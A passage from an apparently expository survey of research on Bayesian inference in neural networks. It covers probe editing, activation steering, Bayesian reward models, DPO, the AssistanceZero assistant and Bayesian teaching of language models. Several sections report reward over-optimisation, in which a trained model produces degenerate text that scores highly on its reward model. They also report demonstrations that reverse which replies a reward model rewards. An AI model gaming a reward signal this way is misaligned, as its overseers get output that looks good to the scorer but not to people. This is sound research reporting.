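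The researchers limit their claim of Bayesian inference to the function from inputs to outputs, but they also examined the network's internals. In the matching task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and removing one particular attention head from the first layer was unusually harmful. These results show that the forecast depends on those parts, but not that any of them contains a posterior. A companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports similar internal patterns in language models such as Pythia, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In Phi-2, attention becomes much more concentrated in later layers. Because nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary text, these similarities are weak evidence that the models compute one.

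### Readable but unused

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether editing the belief in Shai and colleagues' trained Mess3 network changes its forecast. They used a probe to work out which change in the activations should correspond to a given change in belief, made that change, and compared the new forecast with the Bayesian one.

| How the researchers found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after editing |
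|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the effects of edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the belief almost perfectly, but editing along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each direction is

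covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + penalty).

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.5 and the second 100. A penalty of 0.01 barely changes the first weight, to 0.495, but reduces the second to 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

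Shai and colleagues' cross-validation couldn't have detected this problem, because testing the probe on new inputs doesn't reveal it. On sequences left out of the fitting, ordinary regression still recovered the belief about ten times as accurately as the penalised version.

Their conclusion partly holds, because the network contains directions that encode the belief, and editing the activations along them mostly changes the forecast as Bayes' rule predicts. However, the fractal is visibly distorted when read along those directions. The test is also limited because Emneby and colleagues edited the activations at the very end of the network. Since the belief and the next-token forecast determine each other in Mess3, an edit there could be changing a stored forecast instead of a belief.

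The problem also occurs in a larger language model, Llama-2-7B. Emneby and colleagues used the same methods to read people's birth years from it. Editing along the direction from ordinary regression left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit, while the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. Researchers use the same kind of probe to look for posteriors, although a birth year isn't one.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) finds a similar gap in language models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. The assistant's beliefs were still readable in the upper layers, but editing them there no longer changed the model's recommendations. Edits elsewhere did change the recommendations, while random edits of the same kind had little effect. But the edits had to be large, and even then the model didn't always recommend what the new belief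 implied. One possible reason for the gap is that the residual stream can carry a belief past the layers that use it, so the layer where a belief is easiest to read may be the wrong place to test whether it affects the recommendations.

### Changing a belief and checking two forecasts

A belief about a hidden cause should affect predictions of everything that depends on it. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used this to design a stricter test in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. In their data, a cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and each of two effects matches it with probability p. The network sees the cause and its effects in random order, so it sometimes has to predict the cause from an effect and sometimes one effect from the other.

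Suppose that p is 0.8 and the first effect is positive. The cause is then positive with probability 0.8, and the other effect with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If an edit raises the first probability to 0.9, the second should rise to 0.74. In general,

2 × P(effect is positive) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 × P(cause is positive) − 1).

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, and shifted their activations along a single direction after the attention step. The forecasts of the cause and of the unseen effect moved together, closely following this equation. If a network stored the two forecasts separately, we would have no reason to expect a shift along one direction to move them in this proportion, so the joint movement is better evidence for a belief than a change in one forecast would be.

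A probe that read only the edited direction would miss part of the posterior. The position along this direction shows whether the evidence favours a positive cause, a negative one or neither, but not how much evidence there is. It is the same after one positive effect, when the cause is positive with probability 0.8, as after two, when the probability is 0.941. The network's outputs differ between these cases mainly because its final normalisation step amplifies the signal more after two effects.

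The networks also combined evidence in a setting where they had never been trained to predict the cause from both effects. There, the second effect moved the forecast in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) uses a different edit, replacing the belief in one sequence with the belief from another. Partial replacements produced intermediate forecasts. A memorised table of histories would have no entries for these mixtures, so the result supports the view that the network learned a relationship between belief and forecast.

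Researchers running these experiments also need to specify which belief they are editing. After one A in Mess3, the probability that the process is in state A now is 0.850, but the probability that it will be in state A at the next step is 0.773. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that these beliefs require different targets. A researcher who edits one and checks the forecast against the other could wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

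*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares how well a probe reads a belief from the model's internal state with how much the output changes when that belief is replaced. It makes the same comparison for simpler methods, such as predicting from recent pairs of tokens. This control is useful because a probe may be able to read a belief from a network that is using one of those methods instead.

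### Steering as a change of prior

In ordinary language tasks, researchers have no exact posterior to write into the activations, but they can check whether a change to the activations combines with the examples in a prompt as a prior combines with evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) does this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to make some behaviour more likely. The vector is the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on contrasting prompts.

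Bayes' rule predicts a simple pattern if one measures belief in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

In the two-train example, the log odds for "price" start at 0 when the prior odds are even, and each choice of the cheaper train adds 2. Lowering the prior for "price" from 0.5 to 0.2 subtracts 1.39, however many choices the observer has seen. If steering changes a prior, it should also shift the log odds by the same amount at every prompt length, whereas if it changed the strength of each example, its effect would grow with the number of examples.

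Bigelow and colleagues model the probability of the target behaviour as

log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b represents the original prior. They fit the constants a, b, γ and α to each model's behaviour.

Their main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one set for each persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a certain statement. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. The researchers also used a task without a persona, in which the model labeled sentences about finance as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". They swapped the meanings of these labels, so the model had to learn the new meanings from examples.

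| Task and model | Correlation between predicted and observed probabilities |
|---|---|
| Five personas, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Five personas, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Five personas, Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Personas, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Relabelled sentiment | 0.96 |

The correlations are for steering strengths left out of the fitting. The formula also predicted how many examples a model would need before the target behaviour became more likely than not. If b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the model needs 36 examples without steering, but only 16 when steering adds 2 to the log odds.

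The pattern holds over a limited range. With very strong steering, the probability of the target answer moved towards 0.5 even in long prompts, as the models' behaviour began to break down. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

### Why the evidence should grow with N

The term N^(1−α) departs from Bayes' rule for independent examples. Under Bayes' rule, examples with the same likelihood ratio each add the same amount to the log odds, so the log odds grow in proportion to N. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05. After four cheap choices, an observer who discounted evidence this way would give "price" a probability of 0.982, whereas the correct posterior is 0.9997.

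A Bayesian could also discount later examples if she expected them to repeat earlier ones. For example, ten journeys on one season ticket are little better evidence of what a traveller values than one journey. But this would require a different likelihood that specifies how the examples depend on each other, and Bigelow and colleagues don't derive the exponent from such a likelihood.

The paper takes the exponent from earlier findings that a language model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, above some minimum. Adding up these losses over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which the paper uses to scale down the evidence. But the resulting formula doesn't reproduce the power law. With the constants from the example above, going from 64 to 256 examples reduces its predicted loss from 0.127 to about 0.00005, while a power law with α = 0.5 would only halve the loss.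 The exponent is therefore better understood as an empirical correction, like the efficiency factor that Arora and colleagues add to their Bayesian learning curves.

### A good fit without a belief

The formula has the same form as logistic regression, a statistical model in which separate influences add up in log odds. Its S-shaped curve could arise even if the network holds no belief. A language model's last step turns a weighted sum of activations into log odds between possible answers, so a vector that shifts this sum steadily will produce an S-shaped curve whatever the sum represents.

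Half of the answers that match each persona are "no", which rules out the simplest version of this objection, that steering only makes the model more inclined to say "yes". The vector's effect must therefore depend on what the statements mean, but it might still change how the model responds to certain kinds of statement without changing a prior over personas.

The high correlations are also easier to achieve than they may appear. The probabilities range from near 0 to near 1, so any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate strongly with them. The researchers spaced the steering strengths 0.1 apart between −1 and 1, so the strengths they held out for testing were close to others they used for fitting. They also fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples for each prompt length and steering strength, so it may not describe how the model updates on any one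 prompt.

The constant effect of steering across prompt lengths is better evidence, since a change in the prior would produce it and a change in the strength of each example would not. But a fixed preference for certain answers would produce it too. The formula can't separate this preference from a prior because it equates the probability of the matching answer with the posterior for the persona. Mohammadpour and Franke could separate a belief from a preference for one answer because their edited belief had to change two forecasts in a known proportion, but nobody knows what that proportion should be for a persona.

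## Where is the uncertainty about reward when a language model is trained on preferences?

Bigelow and colleagues looked for a prior over personas inside finished language models, where nobody had deliberately put one. During training, developers do build an explicit estimate of what people want, called the reward model, which is a network that scores replies. The standard version has a likelihood like the ones in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but no posterior.

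### One score for each reply

Developers show raters two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer, outputs a single number r for each reply. The Bradley–Terry model links these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Boltzmann choice model with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is one set of weights, and so one reward function.

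Suppose three of four raters prefer reply A. Their choices are most probable when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.75, which makes the difference in reward 1.10. If thirty of forty raters prefer A, the estimate is the same. But a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the share of raters who prefer A gets a different posterior in each case. Both posteriors are Beta distributions, whose two parameters are the number of votes for A plus one and the number against A plus one.

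| Votes for A | Most likely share | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The first row is the usual case, because most preference datasets contain only one comparison per pair. Fitting that comparison alone would push the difference in reward towards infinity. The scores stay finite because the network shares its weights across pairs and training time is limited.

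A reward model's output of 0.75 is a forecast of how raters will vote, not a measure of uncertainty about the reward. Raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed with each other on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. More data would make the forecast more accurate without moving it towards 0 or 1. The standard deviation in the last column does shrink with more data, but a standard reward model has no equivalent.

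The lack of an uncertainty estimate matters once outputs are optimised for high reward. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of over-optimisation, in which a language model learns to score well on the reward model instead of producing replies people prefer. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, the overtrained model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model used in training scored this reply 7.1, while a larger reward model, used as a stand-in for human judgement, scored it −0.9. Nobody writes such text, so the first reward model had seen nothing like it, but its score included no measure of uncertainty.

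### A posterior over texts

Developers usually restrain this search with the penalty that Korbak and colleagues interpret as Bayesian inference. If π₀ is the original language model and π the fine-tuned one, training maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts x drawn from π, so both terms fit into one average:

J(π) = −β × the average under π of log [π(x) / (π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β))].

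Now let π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, as in Korbak and colleagues' formula. The denominator in the brackets is then Z × π*(x), and

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best fine-tuned model is therefore π*, which has the form of a posterior with π₀ as its prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference, the method QVIRL uses.

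In the first section's example, half of the original model's replies recommended the cheap train, the reward for those replies was higher by 1, and β was 0.5. J is 0.5 if the model is left unchanged, 0.653 if it recommends the cheap train every time, and 0.717, the maximum, if it does so in 88.1 per cent of replies.

This posterior is a distribution over texts and assumes a known reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward function, to preserve the variety of the model's replies, which is different from representing uncertainty about the reward.

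Averaging the same objective J over a posterior on reward functions only replaces r with its mean, because the KL term doesn't involve the reward. This is similar to Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. If the reward for recommending the cheap train is certain to be 1, or is equally likely to be 3 or −1, the optimal probability of recommending it is 88.1 per cent either way. Uncertainty about the reward affects the result only if the training objective penalises it or the system can act to reduce it.

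The Bayesian reading separates two kinds of failure. The target π* may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training may fail to reach the target. Over-optimisation is the first kind, and the penalty limits it only by keeping the model close to π₀. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which, at a given distance from the original model, an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. Stopping training early worked about as well.

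### The reward inside the language model

*Direct preference optimisation* removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, solves the formula for π* for the reward:

r(x) = β log(π*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

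P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

The language model can then learn directly from the raters' choices, as a classifier would. The quantity β log(π/π₀) is its *implicit reward*, a term that *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also uses. In the train recommendations, the implicit reward is 0.5 × log(0.881/0.5) = 0.28 for the cheap train and 0.5 × log(0.119/0.5) = −0.72 for the fast one. The difference is 1, which is the reward that produced those probabilities.

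The reward is "implicit" in the sense that no network outputs it, but anyone with both language models can calculate it from their probabilities. This sense is unrelated to implicit Bayesian inference. The result is still a single number for each reply, so a preference by three of four raters implies the same difference in reward as a preference by thirty of forty. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) notes that the reward's quality depends on how well the language model that defines it generates text, and that it can suffer when the training data differ.

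### Disagreement between reward models

A simple way to estimate uncertainty about reward is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
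| Ordinary | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Strange | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

The strange reply gets the higher mean score because one faulty reward model overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out that averaging doesn't stop a language model from exploiting a single ensemble member's mistake. Using the lowest score instead protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the reply.

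However, all the members of an ensemble can overrate the same response. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisenstein and others in which this happened. Members often differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If raters tend to prefer long replies, every member will learn to prefer them, and the variance will be low for the replies they all overrate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also notes that ensembles need extra memory and computation, and gives this as a reason to look for measures of uncertainty that need less.

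### A posterior from the curve of the likelihood

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty about reward from a single reward model, using a *Laplace approximation*. This method finds the most probable weights and measures how sharply the posterior falls off around them. A sharper fall means that the data leave less uncertainty about the weights.

For the four raters, the log-likelihood of the difference in reward peaks at 1.10 with a curvature of 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The approximation is a bell curve centred on 1.10, with a standard deviation of 1/√0.75 = 1.15. For the forty raters, the peak is in the same place, but the curvature is ten times as large and the standard deviation is 0.37. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty leaves −0.06 for the four raters and 0.73 for the forty. (These figures assume a flat prior.)

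A reward model has far too many weights for the full calculation. Yang and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and apply the approximation only to those weights, with a Gaussian prior. The reward of each reply then has a mean, which is the ordinary score, and a variance, which should be larger for replies unlike the training data. Yang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the mean.

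Measuring over-optimisation requires a true reward. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the "gold standard" and labelled pairs of replies. A much smaller model with 70 million parameters learned from those labels. A language model then wrote 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small model picked the highest-scoring reply out of n. A large n selects strongly for high scores, and at n = 12,500 the KL divergence between the chosen replies and the original distribution can reach up to 8.4 nats.

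With the ordinary small model, the gold score of the chosen reply first rose as n increased, then fell. Penalising uncertainty raised gold scores considerably. An ensemble also clearly beat the single model, and adding a Laplace approximation to each member improved the results further. Yang and colleagues report a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, where their method reached the highest gold reward without a KL penalty.

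So over-optimisation falls when the reward model has a spread and the search takes it into account. But the experiment favours the method in one respect, because the gold model supplied every label and the labels therefore had none of the systematic errors that human raters make. If raters reliably preferred flattery, a Bayesian reward model would become more certain that flattery is good as it received more labels. The model's prior is also hard to use as a belief about people. A designer can read "0.5 for price" and disagree with it, but a bell curve over LoRA weights doesn't correspond to any opinion about what people want.

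### A posterior read from the prompt

A reward model of the kinds above has a fixed idea of what people want once training ends. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train one that learns a standard of judgement from examples in its prompt. Each example, or demonstration, consists of a question with a preferred and a rejected reply. The network then reads a new pair and outputs two numbers for each reply, a utility u and a confidence s. Together they define a Beta distribution over z, the probability that the first reply is preferred, with

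mean μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and concentration τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1.

The softplus function turns any number into a positive one. The mean is the Bradley–Terry forecast. The concentration is the sum of the Beta distribution's two parameters, so it is 6 after four raters and 42 after forty.

For a pair in which the first reply was preferred, the training loss is

−(average of log z) + (λ/N) × KL(the network's Beta distribution ‖ the uniform one),

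where N is the number of demonstrations and λ is a constant. The first term rewards the network for predicting the recorded choice, and the second pulls it back towards ignorance, less strongly as N grows. This is amortised inference again.

Hong and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum, at τ = 2 + N/λ. With eight demonstrations and their preferred λ of 0.1, τ is 82. The distribution that minimizes the loss is then the one a Bayesian would hold after 80 unanimous votes. A plain Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the mean towards 1, but this loss stops it at 81/82, or 0.988.

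The mean can be a good forecast, but under the same formula the spread around it largely reflects λ, a setting in the loss. If the first reply is preferred only 75 per cent of the time in situations the network can't tell apart, minimising the average loss moves the mean to 61/82, or 0.744, and leaves τ at 82. A perfectly trained network would be as confident after eight demonstrations that conflict as after eight that agree. Each demonstration adds 10 to τ because λ is 0.1, and would add 2 if λ were 0.5. In the rater example, Bayes' rule requires each vote to add 1, but the demonstrations concern other questions, and Hong and colleagues say they aren't repeated votes on the new pair.

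The network's forecasts adapt to the demonstrations it is given. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one demonstration to 70.8 per cent with 64, about the same as the 70.2 per cent a standard reward model scored without any. Its advantage is that it can adapt when the standard of judgement changes. When the demonstrations favoured the more harmful or dishonest reply, the network followed the reversed standard on up to 89 per cent of pairs, which a fixed reward model can't do. Whoever writes the demonstrations can therefore reverse which replies the model rewards.

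Hong and colleagues also reversed only a fraction of the demonstrations and checked whether the network reversed its judgement on the same fraction of new pairs. The table gives the average difference between the two fractions for several training objectives, on a dataset of safety preferences.

| Training objective | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with demonstrations | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
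| Beta distribution, no pull towards ignorance | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, constant pull | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, pull weakens with N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pull towards the uniform prior, and having the network output a Beta distribution isn't enough on its own. Hong and colleagues call this difference a calibration error, but a good Bayesian could score badly on it. If 30 per cent of the demonstrations are reversed and she treats the reversals as noise, she will choose the usual reply for every new pair and get an error of 0.30. Testing the posterior would require checking whether replies with a mean of 0.7 are preferred 70 per cent of the time.

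In reinforcement learning on mathematics, they multiplied utility by confidence to get a reward, a method they call a heuristic. A small language model trained with this reward solved 53.8 per cent of the problems in a standard test, compared with 51.4 per cent when trained with a standard reward model and 50.4 per cent when trained with a program that checks the answers. With λ = 0.5 it solved 50.2 per cent. The test has 500 problems, so the lead over the standard reward model is 12 problems, which is about the sampling error.

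Hong and colleagues' theorem shows that the preference probability stays below 1 at the minimum of the training loss, which they describe as a guarantee against over-optimisation. The repetitive text about quality was a different problem. It scored highly because it was far from anything in training, where the theorem doesn't limit errors. A test like Yang and colleagues', with a gold reward and an increasingly strong search, would be more informative.

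### People outside the training data

An in-context reward model will also be used with people whose preferences differ from those in its training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study this problem in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They model reward as a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for each type of person. A transformer takes a person's earlier choices as input and predicts the next one.

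A transformer with one simplified attention layer can only average a person's choices and multiply the result by a matrix fixed in training. With a single feature, that matrix is one number. If a person values the better of two options by 2 more than the other, and choosing it counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, her choices average tanh(1) = 0.762, and multiplying by 2.63 recovers the 2. For a new person whose difference in value is 4, the average is 0.964, and the same multiplication gives 2.53. The predicted probability that she picks the better option is then 93 per cent, but the true figure is 98 per cent. More examples don't help, because the average choice rises along a curve as the difference in value grows, and multiplying by a fixed number can only fit a straight line.

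Sun and colleagues prove that one fixed linear map can't extract the information needed to adapt to new people from their choices alone. This doesn't support their broader conclusion that such adaptation is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures", because the choices contain that information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks the better of two options 98.2 per cent of the time must value it 4 units more than the other. An explicit program that used this model as its likelihood, with a broad enough prior, would infer that difference.

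The remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard psychological model of decisions, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. Half the average choice divided by the average time then equals the difference in reward. The two people above would take 0.190 and 0.121 units of time on average, which gives differences of 2 and 4. The relationship is then linear, so a linear map can fit it.

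The researchers also trained GPT-2, an ordinary transformer. The table gives accuracy on simulated people.

| Network and data | Familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, choices only | 0.936 | 0.783 |
| Simplified transformer, choices and times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2, choices only | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

GPT-2 did worse than the simplified network on new types, even though it has no fixed linear map. It probably treated new people as members of the familiar groups, as Raventós and colleagues' experiments suggest. The training types came from only two bell curves, and the new types came from a third. In a real dataset of 42 people choosing between foods, adding response times raised accuracy on new people from 0.631 to 0.705 after 16 examples. With or without response times, the model returns a single prediction, which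 doesn't show whether it has inferred a person's preferences well.

### A network that guesses the goal

In the systems described so far, if any part involves uncertainty, it is the scoring of replies. The language model being trained has no reason to find out what its user wants, because it is scored on a single reply. Assistance games like those Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed do give it a reason, but until recently researchers had solved only tiny ones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train deep networks on a much larger game.

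A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it doesn't see the plan, which is one of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 for each correct action and lose 1 for each incorrect one. If a block is right with probability p, placing it has an expected reward of 2p − 1, the same as the value of going ahead in the off-switch game.

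A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so the clearest lesson in the noisy reward was to stop building. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One recurrent network reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

1. the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
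2. the person's likely next action;
3. the assistant's own next action;
4. the value of the present situation.

A planner uses the first two outputs to simulate what would follow from different actions, and the network learns to imitate the planner's choices. The first output is trained with log loss, so its best forecast is the posterior probability of each block, given everything the person has done. This is implicit Bayesian inference about a reward function. The prior comes from the houses used in training, and the likelihood comes from the simulated person who builds them.

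Laidlaw and colleagues compared models of that simulated person. Their version of the Boltzmann model predicted real players badly, with a cross-entropy (average log loss) of 12.2. A network trained to imitate players scored 1.9 but built too slowly. They chose a combination of imitation and planning, which scored 2.0 and built at a human pace. Correcting an error in this model, which serves as the likelihood, would mean retraining the assistant.

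With the simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26 per cent of each new house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent. In a study, real players rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0.

Laidlaw and colleagues then switched off the planner in the finished assistant, so that the network chose actions directly. The assistant built 27.3 per cent of the house without the planner, compared with 27.0 per cent in a comparable test with it. The network's forecast of the house plan can still be read, but it is no longer used to choose actions. Editing the forecast could change the assistant's next action only if the edit also changed activations that the other outputs share. The uncertainty shaped the assistant's behaviour during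 training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network still uses it.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like deference. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Nobody programmed this behaviour. It follows from treating a correction as evidence about the plan, and the players in the study noticed and liked it. For the same reason, it should fail where the off-switch calculation fails, when the assistant is almost sure of the plan. The assistant could then take a broken block for a slip and put it back. The game has no off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test what happens when the assistant is confident and wrong.

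The assistant can't ask questions either, because the game has no action for it, so it can only wait and watch. Laidlaw and colleagues expect questions to appear if developers train language models in a similar game, with chat messages as the actions. One language model would play a user with a task drawn from a large collection, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. A question would be worth asking whenever its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Nobody has yet shown that this works. The assistant would learn to question a simulated user about tasks from the collection, but real people may want other things or answer differently.

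## Can a language model infer a user's preferences as well as an explicit Bayesian program?

AssistanceZero's network had to predict the goal from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for a Bayesian program to compute the exact posterior, so nobody knows how close the network's predictions came to it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a similar problem with only 624 possible answers. An explicit program can solve this problem exactly, so the language models can be compared against it.

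### The flight recommendation task

An assistant advises a simulated user for five rounds. In each round it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then tells it which flight she prefers. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A weight of −1 for price means that she strongly prefers cheap flights. She always chooses the flight with the highest total of weight × feature. There are 624 possible users, excluding one who is indifferent to all four features.

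The program starts by giving all 624 users equal probability. For each user, the likelihood of the observed choice is 1 if that flight is the best one under that user's weights, and 0 if it isn't. This is the Boltzmann choice model with infinite β. Each choice therefore rules out every user who would have chosen differently, and the remaining users share the probability equally. To recommend a flight, the program averages the weights of the remaining users and picks the best flight for that average.

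A smaller version, with two features, 24 users and two flights per round, shows the steps.

| Round | Flight | Price | Duration | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | B | 0.7 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | C | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | 0.2 | yes |

The choice of A leaves 12 of the 24 possible users. Their average weights are −0.54 for price and 0.29 for duration, because A was cheaper but longer. In round 2 the program therefore scores C at 0.10 and D at −0.21, and recommends C. This is reasonable, since 9 of the 12 users would have chosen C, but the user chooses D. Only three users fit both choices, with weights for price and duration of (−1, −1), (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the program now counts a long flight as a drawback.

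### Language models and people without training

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing is right a third of the time. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the 624 users and scored these participants on the flights they were shown.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
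| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first choice. People improved more than most models but still did much worse than the program. When they had little evidence, they tended to follow simple rules such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

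Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 39 per cent, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds left its accuracy at 37 per cent. They also put the program's exact posterior into the prompt in words, so that Gemma only had to apply it, but its recommendations were still right just 38 per cent of the time. Gemma therefore had trouble both working out what the user wanted and using a known preference to choose a flight.

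These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how well models trained to reason in writing would do. Filbry and colleagues found that some newer models came close to the exact posterior when they could reason before answering, although the prompts gave them the hypotheses and the likelihoods. The table is therefore better evidence of what ordinary training fails to teach than of the limits of current systems.

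### Learning from the program's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in these conversations always recommends the flight the user wants. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommends whatever the Bayesian program would recommend, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Both methods train the language model to predict the assistant's words, without giving it the program's posterior.

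The table shows accuracy after five rounds for models trained only on flights. For flights and hotels, the reference is the Bayesian program. No such program exists for shopping, so the reference there is the same language model fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations.

| Task | Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
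| Flights | Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Flights | Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels | Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping | Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

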